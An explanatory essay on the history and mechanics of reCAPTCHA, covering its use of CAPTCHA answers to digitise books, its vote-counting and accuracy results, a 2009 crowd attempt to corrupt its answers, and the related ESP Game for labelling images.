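# How reCAPTCHA turned human effort into labels and digitised books, and what it teaches about crowdsourcing for AI

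## CAPTCHAs, scanned books and the history of reCAPTCHA

reCAPTCHA is a security service that websites use to tell human visitors from automated programs, or bots. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh launched it in May 2007, and Google has owned it since September 2009. In the first version, a visitor who wanted to open an account or buy a ticket typed two distorted words, one of which software had failed to read in a scanned book or newspaper. The typed answer got the visitor in and also filled a hole in a transcript. The three generations of the service go by v1 (typed words, 2007 to 2018), v2 (a checkbox, with image puzzles as a fallback, from 2014) and v3 (a background score and no puzzle, from 2018). reCAPTCHA is a stock example of crowdsourcing, which means obtaining work from a large, open group of people, and a common claim makes it the ancestor of the labelling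 work behind modern AI.

### What a CAPTCHA is

A CAPTCHA is an automated test designed to be easy for people and hard for programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Unlike in Alan Turing's original test, a computer rather than a person judges whether the other party is a machine.

Websites had good reason to want a test that kept out bots. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues describe a November 1999 poll on the technology site Slashdot that asked which graduate school was best in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT then did the same for theirs. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Free email companies also had bots signing up for thousands of accounts every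 minute.

The 2003 paper defined CAPTCHAs in the style of cryptography. Cryptographers call a cipher secure when breaking it would require solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as factoring very large numbers. Von Ahn and his co-authors used an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence instead. They defined an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f), where S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution over them, and f is a function that gives the right answer to each. For distorted text, S holds the warped pictures of words and f returns the word. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no existing program running within time τ answers a random instance correctly with probability δ or more, and if AI researchers agree that such a program is hard to find.

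A test is then an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β, and if there is a procedure that converts any program passing with probability greater than η into a (δ, τ) solution of some hard AI problem. The gap between people and programs can be small, because repeating the test widens it. A program that passes one test in ten will pass two in a row only one time in a hundred, though repetition takes more of the user's time.

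The group concluded that the second condition creates a "win-win situation". As long as no program passes the test, the website can rely on it. If someone writes a program that passes, the test stops working but an AI problem has been solved, and everyone gains from the solution if the designers chose a useful problem.

That follows from the definition, but it is less certain with real tests and attackers. Yahoo was using a distorted-word test the group had designed, and the computer scientists Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already written a program that passed it about 80% of the time. They regarded the program as real progress in text recognition, but nobody had proved that a program good at reading Yahoo's distortions could read any others. A spammer who did make a general advance would have no reason to publish it, and one who paid people to type the answers would get through without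 any AI. Von Ahn and colleagues also conceded that "hard" meant only hard in the opinion of AI researchers, many of whom expected every such problem to be solved eventually.

A computer must also generate each puzzle together with its solution, or it cannot grade the response. With an ordinary CAPTCHA, the website therefore already has the answer, and what the visitor types is useful only for letting them in. In *Stop Spam. Read Books*, a 2007 Carnegie Mellon University notice, von Ahn estimated that people solved at least 60 million CAPTCHAs a day, at about ten seconds each. That comes to more than 150,000 hours of human work a day, and he wanted to put it to use.

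### Why scanned books needed human readers

Meanwhile, libraries were photographing thousands of old books. Nobody can search the text in a photograph of a page, and a blind reader's software cannot read it aloud. Digitisers therefore run optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of printed text into machine-readable text, and then somebody corrects the mistakes.

*reCAPTCHA*, a 2008 report in *Science* by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, estimated that OCR could not recognise about 20% of the words in older print with faded ink and yellowed pages. A New York Times article of March 2011, reprinted by NDTV, gave a range of 10% to 30% for nineteenth-century English texts. OCR relies on the shapes of letters, which age and handling distort. Ink bleeds until neighbouring letters run together. Old type sits crooked on the page and varies from one letter to the next, and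 stains, watermarks and readers' underlinings add stray marks. If errors were independent, a 20% error rate would give a ten-word sentence roughly a one in ten chance of having every word recognised correctly.

People could repair the damage with the standard method, "key and verify", in which two typists transcribe the same text separately and any differences are then resolved. It gets more than 99% of words right, but it cost so much that archives reserved it for extremely important documents.

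Von Ahn's group saw that the words on which OCR failed were suitable for CAPTCHAs, since most people could read them and the best available programs could not. Nobody knew the right answer to an unknown word, so the service could not grade responses to it directly and paired it with a control word whose answer it did know. This departed from the 2003 rules, under which a CAPTCHA could not depend on a secret database. According to a note in the *Science* paper, the security argument assumes that no attacker has gained access to reCAPTCHA's secret database.

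### Labels, and why machine learning needs them

A label is a human answer attached to a piece of data, such as the word "horse" attached to a photograph of a horse. Much of machine learning depends on such pairs. A program starts with a poor guess about each picture, compares the guess with the label, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the next guess is a little closer. After enough examples, it can identify horses in photographs that nobody has labelled. Researchers also hold some labelled examples back from training to check whether what the program has learned applies to new examples.

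The 2003 paper already included a labelling test, Animal-PIX, which showed the visitor a distorted picture of a common animal and a choice of twenty names. It relied on existing labels and produced no new ones, because the tester had to know the animal beforehand. reCAPTCHA showed the visitor a word the operator did not know, so the answer was new information.

A typed word attached to a picture of that word is a label. An archive can put the word in its transcript, or an engineer can use the label to train a program to read better. The method in the *Science* paper does the first, and has no step in which the OCR software learns from the answers. The paper also suggests, near the end, that a similar method might be used to tag large quantities of images.

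### From the Internet Archive to Google

Carnegie Mellon ran the original service with support from the chip maker Intel and offered it free to any website. The answers went to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library in San Francisco. Reference works often give the launch date as 27 May 2007, a Sunday, but TechNewsWorld's *Antispam Word Jumbles to Help Digitize Books*, written that week, puts the start on a Wednesday. By the Thursday night, about 300 websites had signed up and their visitors had transcribed 20,000 words. One of the first books was John Dewey's *Psychology*.

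Within a year there was a second recipient, The New York Times, which wanted a clean text of its archive back to 1851. According to Scientific American's *If You Use the Web, You May Have Already Been Enlisted*, from August 2008, Carnegie Mellon stored the answers on its hard drives and sent them to whichever organisation had asked for the transcription. Von Ahn would not give exact costs, citing nondisclosure agreements with clients. A Times executive later said the paper chose reCAPTCHA because "Luis's method was faster and cheaper". The project was therefore already partly commercial before Google took it over, and von Ahn had founded a company, ReCAPTCHA Inc., in 2008. By February 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *reCaptcha* (2009), the project was about halfway through every edition of the Times from 1851 to 1980.

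Google announced its purchase of reCAPTCHA, for an undisclosed price, on 16 September 2009. In *Perfect Fit*, Carnegie Mellon University's notice about the sale, von Ahn said people had assumed a connection with Google from the start. Google had already licensed his ESP Game in 2006 for its Google Image Labeler. After the sale, he kept his university post and also worked at Google's Pittsburgh office.

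Writing for Google, von Ahn and Cathcart (2009) reported in *Teaching computers to read* that more than 100,000 websites used reCAPTCHA. They said Google would use it for fraud and spam protection and for its own scanning of books and newspapers, which supplied Google Books and Google News Archive Search. From then on, Google both ran the test and was a main recipient of the answers. The announcement said that "crowds teach computers" to read scanned text, which could describe either use of a label. By March 2011, reCAPTCHA was Google's main method of checking the text in Google Books. Von Ahn put the rate at several million words a day, all of them English.

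### Street numbers, image grids and scores

Stevens (2012) reported in *Google reCAPTCHAs now featuring Street View addresses* that some users in March 2012 were seeing a photograph of a house number in place of one of the two words. The photographs came from Street View, Google's collection of street-level pictures. Google kept the answers, but it was unclear even at the time what it wanted them for. In a statement printed in Gizmodo's *Google Finally Puts Captchas to Good Use*, Google called the images an experiment in fighting bots and mentioned that it often extracted data from Street View to improve Google Maps. A spokesperson told InfoWorld that the company did not intend to turn users into data-entry workers or have them confirm its map data. Gizmodo nevertheless took the test to be crowdsourced data checking.

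Two years later Google (2014) described a program that read difficult street numbers in Street View with 90% accuracy, using technology from both the Street View and reCAPTCHA teams. It could also read reCAPTCHA's own distorted words, with 99.8% accuracy on the hardest ones. Google had broken its own test and solved a useful problem in doing so, which was the other half of the bargain of 2003. Blum was about right when he told Scientific American in 2008 to expect "a few good years" out of reCAPTCHA.

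Google introduced its replacement on 3 December 2014. *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) describes a checkbox backed by a risk analysis, which judged visitors by their behaviour before, during and after the test. Most visitors would tick the box and carry on. Those the software could not confidently classify got a further puzzle, which on phones could be a grid of photographs where they tapped every picture that matched a clue. Shet gave cats and turkeys as examples and described the grid as a classic computer-vision problem, image labelling. Google again ran the service and received the answers. It was fairly open about wanting them. On *Easy on humans*, the product page for the new version, it told website owners that each solved CAPTCHA helped "digitize text, annotate images, and build machine learning datasets".

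Websites did not have to switch, so typed words and checkboxes were both in use for more than three years. Google shut v1 down on 31 March 2018, which ended the transcription of books. In October 2018 it released v3, which monitors how a visitor behaves on a site and gives the site's owner a score. Visitors have no puzzle to solve in v3, so they produce no labels, although Google still receives data about their visits. Image grids remain in use on sites with v2. In 2026 Google added a code that some users must scan with a phone.

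### Two views of the exchange

Von Ahn and his colleagues argued that people would spend those ten seconds on a security test anyway, and that reCAPTCHA used that otherwise wasted effort to digitise books. Critics argue that it took unpaid work from people who mostly did not know they were working, and that much of the benefit went to Google after 2009.

Some of this disagreement is about fairness, and no measurement will settle it. A good deal of it, though, turns on matters of fact:

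- Did a word from an old book take longer to type than the random letters it replaced, and how much time did the image grids add?
- What were the answers worth, and to whom?
- Did users know? Every v1 test carried a button that explained the project, yet The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2009 that most people were unaware of it.
- Which answers trained a learning system, and which only corrected a transcript or let somebody buy a ticket?
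- Does the test still keep bots out? If it does not, nobody can say that the effort was needed for security anyway.

The claim about ancestry needs different evidence. It depends on how ImageNet's creators obtained labels for its photographs, which researchers used to train a generation of vision systems, and how AI companies obtain human judgements now.

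## How the two-word test produced accurate transcriptions

The people who typed reCAPTCHA's words had no training, spent a few seconds on each test and were usually trying to do something else. Even so, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues reported in *Science* that their combined answers were about as accurate as professional transcription. That accuracy depended on which words the system showed them and how it combined their answers.

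### Choosing the words

Two different OCR programs read each scanned page. Software then lined up the two outputs and marked a word as "suspicious" if the programs disagreed about it or if it was missing from an English dictionary.

The dictionary check and the comparison between two OCR programs each caught mistakes that the other would miss. A patent application by von Ahn, Blum and Maurer (2008), *Controlling Access to Computer Systems and for Annotating Media Files*, includes a line from a book that OCR had turned into "niis aged pntkm at society were distinguished from". The book evidently had "This aged portion of society were distinguished from". A dictionary check catches "niis" and "pntkm", but "at" is an English word, so the software could catch that error only if the second program read the word differently.

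The sorting worked well. According to the *Science* paper, at least one program had misread about 96% of the suspicious words, so people spent little time on words that both programs had got right. Both programs had correctly read 99.74% of the words that were not suspicious. The other 0.26% went into the transcript with errors because no person checked them.

The system showed each suspicious word beside a control word, in random order. When a visitor got the control word right, the system let them in and recorded the other answer as a plausible guess. Visitors passed 96.1% of the time and took about as long as they did on ordinary CAPTCHAs.

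The two-word test assumes that visitors cannot tell which word the system already knows. Von Ahn, Blum and Maurer therefore suggested taking both words from the same document, so that the typeface and damage matched, and distorting them in the same way.

The distortion was also meant to stop malicious programs from getting false answers accepted. The system showed each unknown word to several people and warped it differently each time. Otherwise a program could store the picture, recognise it when it reappeared and repeat the same false answer until the system accepted it. The warping kept out programs only slightly better at reading than the two OCR programs as well. Attack programs that could read more than 90% of some conventional CAPTCHAs failed on every reCAPTCHA the researchers tried. But the distortion made the words harder to transcribe than the clean scans a hired typist would have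 used.

Control words also had to be hard for machines to read, so the system used only words that both OCR programs had failed to read and that people had since agreed on. It chose from more than 100,000 such words and showed common and rare ones equally often, so a program guessing at random would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. The conventional limit for a CAPTCHA is one success in 10,000.

A large supply of control words also matters for accuracy. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes control questions, also called gold questions, as a fundamental quality check. It warns that workers start to recognise and flag them when the pool is small. Projects often have to pay somebody to write more, but reCAPTCHA's visitors produced new control words by agreeing on transcriptions.

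These words made up about 4% of the words in the scanned books, which let von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues quantify the "win-win" idea of 2003. They calculated that a program able to read a fraction p of the tests could improve OCR accuracy on the same books by 0.04p. A program that passed half the tests could therefore raise OCR accuracy by two percentage points, if its maker shared it with the digitisers.

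### Counting the votes

Each person's answer counted as one vote and each OCR guess as half a vote. A spelling needed at least 2.5 votes to go into the transcript.

Suppose the printed word is "modern", in worn type where the "r" and "n" have run together. The table shows how the vote goes when one OCR program reads the word correctly and when both get it wrong. In both cases, everyone who sees the word types it correctly.

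| Step | One program right | Both programs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OCR guesses | "modern" and "modem", half a vote each | "modem" and "rnodern", half a vote each |
| First person types "modern" | "modern" has 1.5 votes | "modern" has 1 vote |
| Second person types "modern" | 2.5 votes: accepted | 2 votes |
| Third person types "modern" | Not needed | 3 votes: accepted, and becomes a control word |

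In the right-hand column, the word becomes a control word because the first three people gave the same answer, which differed from both programs' answers. In the left-hand column it does not, because one program could already read it.

One person's answer was never enough to accept a word. If both programs read an unusual surname the same way and the dictionary lacked it, the surname would start with one vote, and one person would bring it only to two, short of the 2.5 it needed. The programs' half votes could also help a wrong word get accepted. If the first two people misread "modern" as "modem", and one program had made the same mistake, "modem" would reach 2.5 votes and go into the transcript. The researchers found that the exact weights made little difference as long as people counted for more than programs.

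When people disagreed about a word, the system showed it to more people and took the answer with the most votes. Visitors could also press a button to ask for a different pair of words. If six people rejected a word this way before a spelling was chosen, the system discarded it as unreadable.

Most words were settled quickly. Two answers were enough for 67.87% of them, three for 17.86%, four for 7.10% and five for 3.11%. The remaining 4.06% took six or more, or were unreadable. Counting that last group as six gives a minimum average:

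2(0.6787) + 3(0.1786) + 4(0.0710) + 5(0.0311) + 6(0.0406) ≈ 2.58 answers per word.

This fits the totals for the first year, when people solved more than 1.2 billion tests and deciphered more than 440 million words, or about 2.73 tests per word. Some words took more than six answers, and others were unreadable or still waiting for votes, which would explain a small difference. If the system had asked six people about every word instead of stopping early, it would have needed more than twice as many answers.

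The patent application describes an earlier version with looser rules, in which two matching human answers were enough to accept a word, and an unknown word could become a control word after a single plausible guess. By late November 2007, after six months, people had solved over 250 million tests and deciphered over 150 million words. That is about 1.67 tests per word, fewer than the two answers each word needed, presumably because one test could add a vote to both of its words. Using words as controls this early was efficient but risky, because a control word with a wrong stored answer would fail people who read it correctly. Under the later rule in *Science*, a word needed three matching answers before it could become a control. The inventors also described returning a control word to the unknown words if people kept getting it "wrong".

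Finally, software allowed for common typing errors when it compared answers. Many people left out the space between the two words, or skipped capitals and punctuation. Turkish users often typed the dotless "ı" on their keyboards instead of "i". Others swapped two letters or hit a neighbouring key. The software also used word frequencies in the particular book to choose the most likely reading, so a name that appeared on every other page would have an advantage over a similar word that appeared nowhere else in the book.

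Visitors did not have to type the control word perfectly. The inventors suggested allowing one typing error per word, and according to Google's later help page for reCAPTCHA v1, Google accepted small mistakes from visitors it was confident were human. By then it was also giving these visitors an easier test with only one word. That word needed a known answer, so these tests probably added nothing to any transcript.

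### The test against professional typists

To measure accuracy, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues took a random sample of 50 scanned New York Times articles from 1860, 1865, 1908, 1935 and 1970. Two professionals transcribed them to provide a reference text of 24,080 words. A word with even one wrong letter counted as wrong.

| Method | Words wrong | Words right |
|---|---|---|
| One OCR program | 3,976 | 83.5% |
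| reCAPTCHA | 216 | 99.1% |
| Professional transcription, before correction | 189 | 99.2% |

With independent errors, reCAPTCHA would get every word of a ten-word sentence right about 91% of the time.

Much of the reCAPTCHA transcript was unchecked OCR output, so the overall figure makes the human part look more accurate than it was. The paper does not give a separate error rate for the words people typed, but an upper limit can be calculated from its other numbers. About a quarter of words were suspicious, which would be 6,020 in this sample. If all 216 errors were among them, the error rate on suspicious words would be roughly 3.6%. Some errors must have been among the other 18,060 words. If 0.26% of those were wrong, they account for about 47 errors, and the rate on suspicious words falls to about 2.8%.

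The quarter is an average for scanned books, and the paper does not give the number of suspicious words in these 50 articles. Other results from the same sample suggest that a quarter is about right. One program was wrong on 16.5% of the words, and both were wrong on 7.3%. If the second program was about as accurate as the first, at least one of them was wrong on about 16.5 + 16.5 − 7.3 = 25.7% of the words.

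Another calculation needs no assumption about suspicious words. Both programs misread 7.3% of the sample, or about 1,760 words. The digitisers most needed people for these words, because no method of choosing between the two programs' outputs could have recovered them. reCAPTCHA made 216 errors in all, so it must have got more than 1,500 of the 1,760 right, or at least about 88%.

The comparison with professionals is a bit less secure. The gap of 27 words could easily be chance, so it is fair to call the result a tie. But the researchers used the professional transcript as their answer key and went back to correct it where reCAPTCHA appeared to be wrong. A word that reCAPTCHA and the typists misread in the same way would therefore have counted as correct for both. The inventors acknowledged in the patent application that people do make the same mistakes, so both error counts are probably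 slightly low.

That earlier document also reports higher accuracy on what appears to be the same sample, with over 99.5% for reCAPTCHA and 82% for OCR. It put the professional standard at over 99.5%, while the *Science* paper put it at over 99%, so reCAPTCHA matched the professionals in both documents, but against different standards. The later figures are more reliable because the errors were counted and inspected by hand. They also include a direct count of the professionals' errors, which is better evidence than an industry guarantee. Still, a test on one English-language newspaper provides little evidence of how well reCAPTCHA would transcribe handwriting or a damaged book from 1700.

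### 17,600 books and 1,500 typists

By the summer of 2008, people were deciphering more than 4 million suspicious words a day, up from about 1.5 million the previous November. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues expressed these totals as equivalent numbers of books and typists.

The estimate of how many books were transcribed is based on a book of 400 pages with 250 words on each, or 100,000 words. A quarter of those would be suspicious, so people would need to decipher 25,000 words per book, and OCR would supply the rest. The 440 million words deciphered in the first year therefore equal 17,600 books, and 4 million words a day equal 160 books a day.

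The number of typists comes from the full text of the books:

- 160 books a day contain 16 million words, or 112 million a week.
- A typist working 40 hours a week at 60 words a minute produces 144,000 words.
- Typing 112 million words once would take about 778 people.
- Key and verify needs everything typed twice, which makes about 1,556 people.

This agrees with the published figure of more than 1,500. The comparison is therefore with a workforce that has no OCR and types every word, as the paper states. Two accounts from 2008 left out that condition. In the university's announcement, *Computer users are digitizing books quickly and accurately with Carnegie Mellon method* (2008), von Ahn mentioned 4 million words a day and then said it would take more than 1,500 people to match the weekly output. *Using our powers for good* (Yong, 2008) made the same comparison. But 4 million words a day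 is 28 million a week, which about 390 typists could type twice. An archive that already had OCR and needed people only for the doubtful words would have required roughly a quarter of the published workforce.

### Mistakes that voting could not fix

Voting works well against mistakes that people make independently. If one person in twenty mistypes a word, two people will both mistype it only once in 400, and even then they will seldom type the same wrong answer. Voting helps little when something leads everyone to the same wrong answer, or when nobody sees the word.

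Before OCR can read a word, it has to decide where the word starts and ends, which is called segmentation. According to the *Science* paper, segmentation and the alignment of the two OCR outputs were the biggest source of errors in the accuracy test. In some places both programs had missed a word or a group of words. Nothing marked the gap as suspicious, so visitors were never asked to fill it. When a program cut a word in the wrong place, everyone could type the fragment exactly as they saw it and the transcript would still be wrong.

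Two programs could also make the same mistake. If both read "modern" as "modem", they would agree on a word that is in the dictionary, and it would go straight into the transcript. Having more people vote on each disputed word would not catch this error, because the system would not show the word to anyone.

Words were harder to read because reCAPTCHA showed them without the rest of the sentence, which a professional typist can use to work out a smudged word. People got 93.7% of four-letter control words right and 96.7% of seven-letter ones. The researchers thought the extra letters gave readers more context. Familiarity with English also helped. Success rates ranged from 97.1% to 97.4% in English-speaking countries and from 92.6% to 96.9% elsewhere.

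Yong found reCAPTCHA's accuracy more impressive because people saw the words without context. This lack of context clearly did little harm on the Times articles, but it could cause more errors in older books. English printers before about 1800 often used a long "s" that looks very like an "f". Shown "same" from such a book on its own, most people would type "fame", and a vote would confirm the mistake. The accuracy test did not cover this problem, because its oldest articles were from 1860, after printers had stopped using the long "s".

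### Deliberate wrong answers

A visitor who had worked out which word was the control could type that one correctly and type anything for the other. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues judged it infeasible for an attacker to do this on a large scale to fill the database with false answers and turn them into control words. The first three visitors to see a word would all have to give the same false answer, and each would have to pass a different control word. An attacker guessing at random would have a (1/100,000)³, or 1 in 10¹⁵, chance of passing all three.

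The estimate of 1 in 10¹⁵ is arithmetically correct, but it assumes random guessing, which only a program would do. People can read the control word, and at the average success rate of 96.1%, three people would all pass about 89% of the time. The estimate therefore doesn't apply to a crowd of people who have agreed on a wrong answer for the unknown word.

Such a crowd turned up in April 2009, when users of the message board 4chan tried to rig Time magazine's online poll of the world's most influential people in favour of the board's founder, known as moot. They also wanted the first letters of the leading names to spell out a message. Their programs cast thousands of votes a minute until Time added reCAPTCHA, which stopped them at once.

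According to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), the group next tried to read the tests with OCR, but gave up after a few days. They then decided to type the control word correctly and the same obscene word for every unknown one. They reasoned that if they did this often enough, the obscene word would become the accepted answer to a large share of the tests, and their programs could resume voting by typing it. They knew the word might also end up in digitised books for years to come, and that seems to have been part of the appeal.

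Ben Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, replied that the attack would not work. The system sent each word to several people, and it handled so many words that the attackers were very unlikely to see the same one often enough. It also had filters for people who kept typing offensive answers. When a commenter pointed out that the group could have used an inoffensive word such as "cabbage", Maurer said that the offensive-word filter was only one of several, and that a false result was essentially impossible even without it. Von Ahn said that reCAPTCHA served over 400 million tests a week, while the attackers accounted for about 200,000 and would have needed at least 100 times more to have any effect.

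Those are the operators' own assurances, but we can check them. Suppose all 200,000 answers arrived in one week with the same false word. They would make up one in 2,000 of that week's 400 million answers. Since the system chose words at random, the chance that a given word got its first three answers from attackers would be (1/2,000)³, or one in 8 billion. At 2.58 answers per word, 400 million answers cover about 155 million words, so the expected number of false control words is about 0.02 a week, or roughly one every fifty weeks if the attack continued. False words could enter the transcript several times more easily, because the three false answers would not have to be the first three, but the number would still be tiny.

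If the attackers submitted 100 times as many false answers, their share would be one in 20, and about one word in 8,000 would be transcribed wrongly, or more than 19,000 words a week. This is a millionfold increase in errors, because errors grow with the cube of the attackers' share. Von Ahn's estimate of what the attackers needed was therefore about right.

The real flood was probably much smaller than 200,000, because the group was short of time, dropped the plan and voted by hand. The reCAPTCHA team, replying to Scott C (2009) in *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, put the total typed by hand at about 200,000 tests, which took hundreds of hours. Before the test was added, the group had submitted tens of millions of votes. reCAPTCHA made cheating much slower, but about a dozen determined people, with some help, kept at it, and the poll still ended with moot in first place and the message intact.

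Their shortcuts showed that the control word was not well hidden. The group wrote a guide to telling the two words apart by their appearance and by the kind of word. According to Music Machinery, the guide doubled their typing speed, because they usually had to type only one word. Maurer thought people were only so-so at telling the words apart. Either way, the practice did little harm to the books. People who skip the unknown word or type rubbish for it rarely agree on a wrong answer, so instead of creating a false majority, they mostly make the system ask somebody else.

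reCAPTCHA's real protection against a coordinated crowd was its size, together with the random choice of words. Smaller projects do not have it. Had the service handled only a million tests a week, 200,000 false answers would have been a fifth of the total, and about one word in 125 would have become a false control word.

A small project can monitor its workers instead. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), researchers hired people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to label Reddit posts. They required an approval rating of at least 98%, but still found several prolific workers who were labelling posts without reading them. Each post had eight labels, so the researchers compared every worker with the majority of the other seven. They removed the labels of anyone who agreed less than a quarter of the time and had the posts relabelled. They opened later batches only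 to people with at least 20 labels and an agreement rate of at least half. This method requires a record of each worker, which is hard to build from visitors who type two words and leave. It is also harsher for opinions than for print, because a careful reader may disagree with seven others about the politics of a post, whereas a printed word has a right answer.

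## The case that reCAPTCHA reused effort already being spent

reCAPTCHA could ask several people about every doubtful word because websites were already making people solve CAPTCHAs by the million. That fact was also von Ahn's main argument for the project.

Von Ahn had helped to spread CAPTCHAs himself. In *reCAPTCHA and Duolingo* (2020), an interview for the programme How I Built This, he recalled sending Yahoo the code for an early CAPTCHA for free. Yahoo had it running within about a week, and within a couple of years most large websites had copied it. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues estimated that by 2008 people were typing more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, and they called this effort "otherwise wasted".

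Von Ahn made the argument most fully in *Massive-scale online collaboration*, a talk he gave in April 2011. He said people were by then completing 200 million CAPTCHAs a day. He was proud of this until he calculated that, at ten seconds each, they took up about 500,000 hours of human time a day. He saw no way to abolish the tests because websites relied on them for security, so he looked for an enormous problem that computers could not solve and people could work on in ten-second pieces.

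The argument is that digitising books takes only the extra time a visitor needs to solve a reCAPTCHA instead of an ordinary CAPTCHA. The researchers' own timing test found no significant difference between the two. At ten seconds each, the first year's 1.2 billion reCAPTCHAs took about 3.3 million hours. In von Ahn's view, digitising books added almost none of that time, because people would have spent it on some other CAPTCHA.

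The claim that reCAPTCHA reused existing effort holds better for some websites than for others. According to Carnegie Mellon University, von Ahn hoped at the launch to replace as many conventional CAPTCHAs as possible with reCAPTCHA, and visitors to sites that made the switch were already spending the effort. But Time magazine had no such test on its 2009 poll until bots overran it, so its voters started typing words they would not otherwise have typed. Von Ahn could fairly reply that the bots had made some test necessary, but that reply is weaker for a small site with few bots that added reCAPTCHA because it was free. The researchers' count of 40,000 sites in July 2008 does not distinguish between these kinds of site.

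### What each party got out of it

Visitors typed the two words to get something they wanted, such as an email account or a concert ticket. Those who could not tell which word was the unknown one saved no work by trying to skip it. A visitor who typed one word correctly and rubbish for the other would pass only half the time, when the correct answer happened to be for the control word. They would need two attempts on average, so they would type two real words, as many as an honest visitor, and wait for an extra test to load. Only people who had learned to spot the control word, like the 4chan group, saved any work. Everyone else could ask for a new pair of words or leave the site.

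Website owners had practical reasons to choose reCAPTCHA even if they had no interest in old books. It was free, it stopped programs that broke other CAPTCHAs, and it took visitors no longer than the alternatives.

Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues also reported that users complained less after a site switched to reCAPTCHA, partly because some of them liked helping to digitise human knowledge. Their evidence for this goodwill was a search for blog posts praising the project, but people who blog about a CAPTCHA are not typical users. Yong wrote that same summer that most users were completely unaware they were helping, so goodwill can't have done much to motivate them.

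The operator ran the servers, got the transcriptions and sold some of them. According to Smerity's (2020) listener's notes, *NPR's How I Built This on Luis von Ahn and reCAPTCHA / Duolingo*, The New York Times paid $42,000 for each year of its archive, and reCAPTCHA could transcribe a year of newspapers in a week. Readers got old books and newspapers they could search.

So money did change hands, but nobody had to pay the people typing. The website already made them pass a test to get something they wanted, and the operator attached its own task to that test. The website lost nothing by allowing this, and the operator didn't have to recruit workers or send them payments of a fraction of a cent.

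It also made the project huge. In the 2011 talk, von Ahn counted about 350,000 websites, including Facebook, Twitter and Ticketmaster, and 750 million people who had each helped to digitise at least one word. *Duolingo* (2012), a notice for a lecture by von Ahn, put the number of people at more than a billion. He liked to compare this with the pyramids, the Panama Canal and the moon landing, which he said had taken about 100,000 people each. Comparing the number of people overstates the labour that went into reCAPTCHA, since those who worked on the other projects did so for months or years. If 750 million people typed one test each, they would have worked about 2 million hours in total, or roughly what 1,000 people do in a year of full-time work.

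His figure of 100 million words digitised a day also probably refers to answers rather than finished words. Finishing 100 million words a day would take 258 million tests at the 2.58 answers per word implied by the *Science* results, more than all the CAPTCHAs he had just said people were typing worldwide. A month earlier he had put the rate at several million words a day.

### Human computation and the ESP Game

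reCAPTCHA belonged to a research programme that von Ahn called human computation, which means organising many people to perform steps of a calculation that computers cannot yet do. He traced the idea, in an interview published by McDowell (2025), to a lecture he heard in about 2002 on getting computers to solve crosswords. On the flight afterwards he noticed that everyone in his row was doing a crossword, and wondered why anybody needed a computer for it when people were doing it for free.

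He then looked for things people would do for their own reasons that could also produce useful answers. His best-known attempt before reCAPTCHA was the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish designed to label every picture on the web (*Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, 2004).

The game paired two strangers at random and showed them the same picture. They could not communicate, and each tried to type a word the other would also type. If one player tried "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other tried "handbag" and then "purse", they matched on "purse", scored points and moved on to the next picture. A round lasted two and a half minutes and had up to fifteen pictures, with a large bonus for matching on all of them. Both players had to press "pass" to skip a picture.

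The word two players agreed on was usually a good label for the picture, even though nobody had asked them to describe it, because strangers who share only a picture have little else to go on. Each agreed word became a "taboo word" for that picture, and the next pair could not use it, its plural or any phrase containing it. Later pairs had to find something more specific than "man" or "dog", so the picture gathered several different labels. In a version von Ahn described in *Games with a Purpose* (2006), pictures with more taboo words were also worth more points. When pairs kept skipping a picture, the system retired it for a few months.

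As with reCAPTCHA, a crowd could have cheated by agreeing in advance on an answer, such as "a", and typing it every time. Von Ahn and Dabbish planned to watch for a sudden drop in the time pairs took to agree. They would then pair the cheats with recordings of earlier players, who would not have typed "a".

Over four months in 2003, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures, or a little over four per picture. More than 80% of the players came back on another day, and 33 of them played over 1,000 rounds. The researchers asked fifteen people who had never played to look at twenty labelled pictures. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of a picture's first six labels to describe it to someone who couldn't see it, and found only 0.1 irrelevant. But the test used only pictures with more than five labels, and only 1,023 pictures had that many.

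The researchers calculated that 5,000 people playing around the clock could put one label on each of the 425 million images in Google's index in 31 days. The arithmetic is right, since a pair of players produced 3.89 labels a minute, but the real game was much smaller. At that rate, its 1.27 million labels would have taken about 10,900 hours of individual play, an average of about four people playing at any moment over four months.

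Labels that two strangers agree on can also add little information. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic pointed out in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that players do best by typing the obvious, and that a language model could often have predicted the new label from the existing ones. A picture in the 2004 paper has the labels "dog" and "canine", and the second adds nothing to the first. But a correctly typed word from a damaged newspaper provides information that no one had before.

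Von Ahn now describes the 2006 licensing deal behind Google Image Labeler as a sale. That September, Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* (2006) credited the ESP Game with producing very accurate labels without anyone having to pay for the labour. Von Ahn told the Stanford audience in McDowell's recording that the labels helped image search and that people used them to train computers. He and Dabbish had suggested the training use in 2004, when they wrote that computer vision lacked large databases of labelled pictures to learn from. In that respect, the game resembles later AI labelling more closely than reCAPTCHA's typed words do. In Odd Lots' *Duolingo's CEO on Language Learning, AI and the End of CAPTCHAs*, von Ahn described improving computer programs as part of reCAPTCHA's original idea too, but the method he published in 2008 used the answers only to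 complete transcripts.

### Games, gates and volunteers

The ESP Game had to be fun or it would have produced nothing. A reporter for Science News found it hard to stop playing and kept hoping to climb the list of top players. A security test doesn't need to be fun. In Acquired's *Why Duolingo Worked*, von Ahn said that adding game features makes little difference to things people have to do anyway, such as an English exam for university entry, but a great deal of difference to things they can abandon. reCAPTCHA was more like the exam, because people did it even though it was dull.

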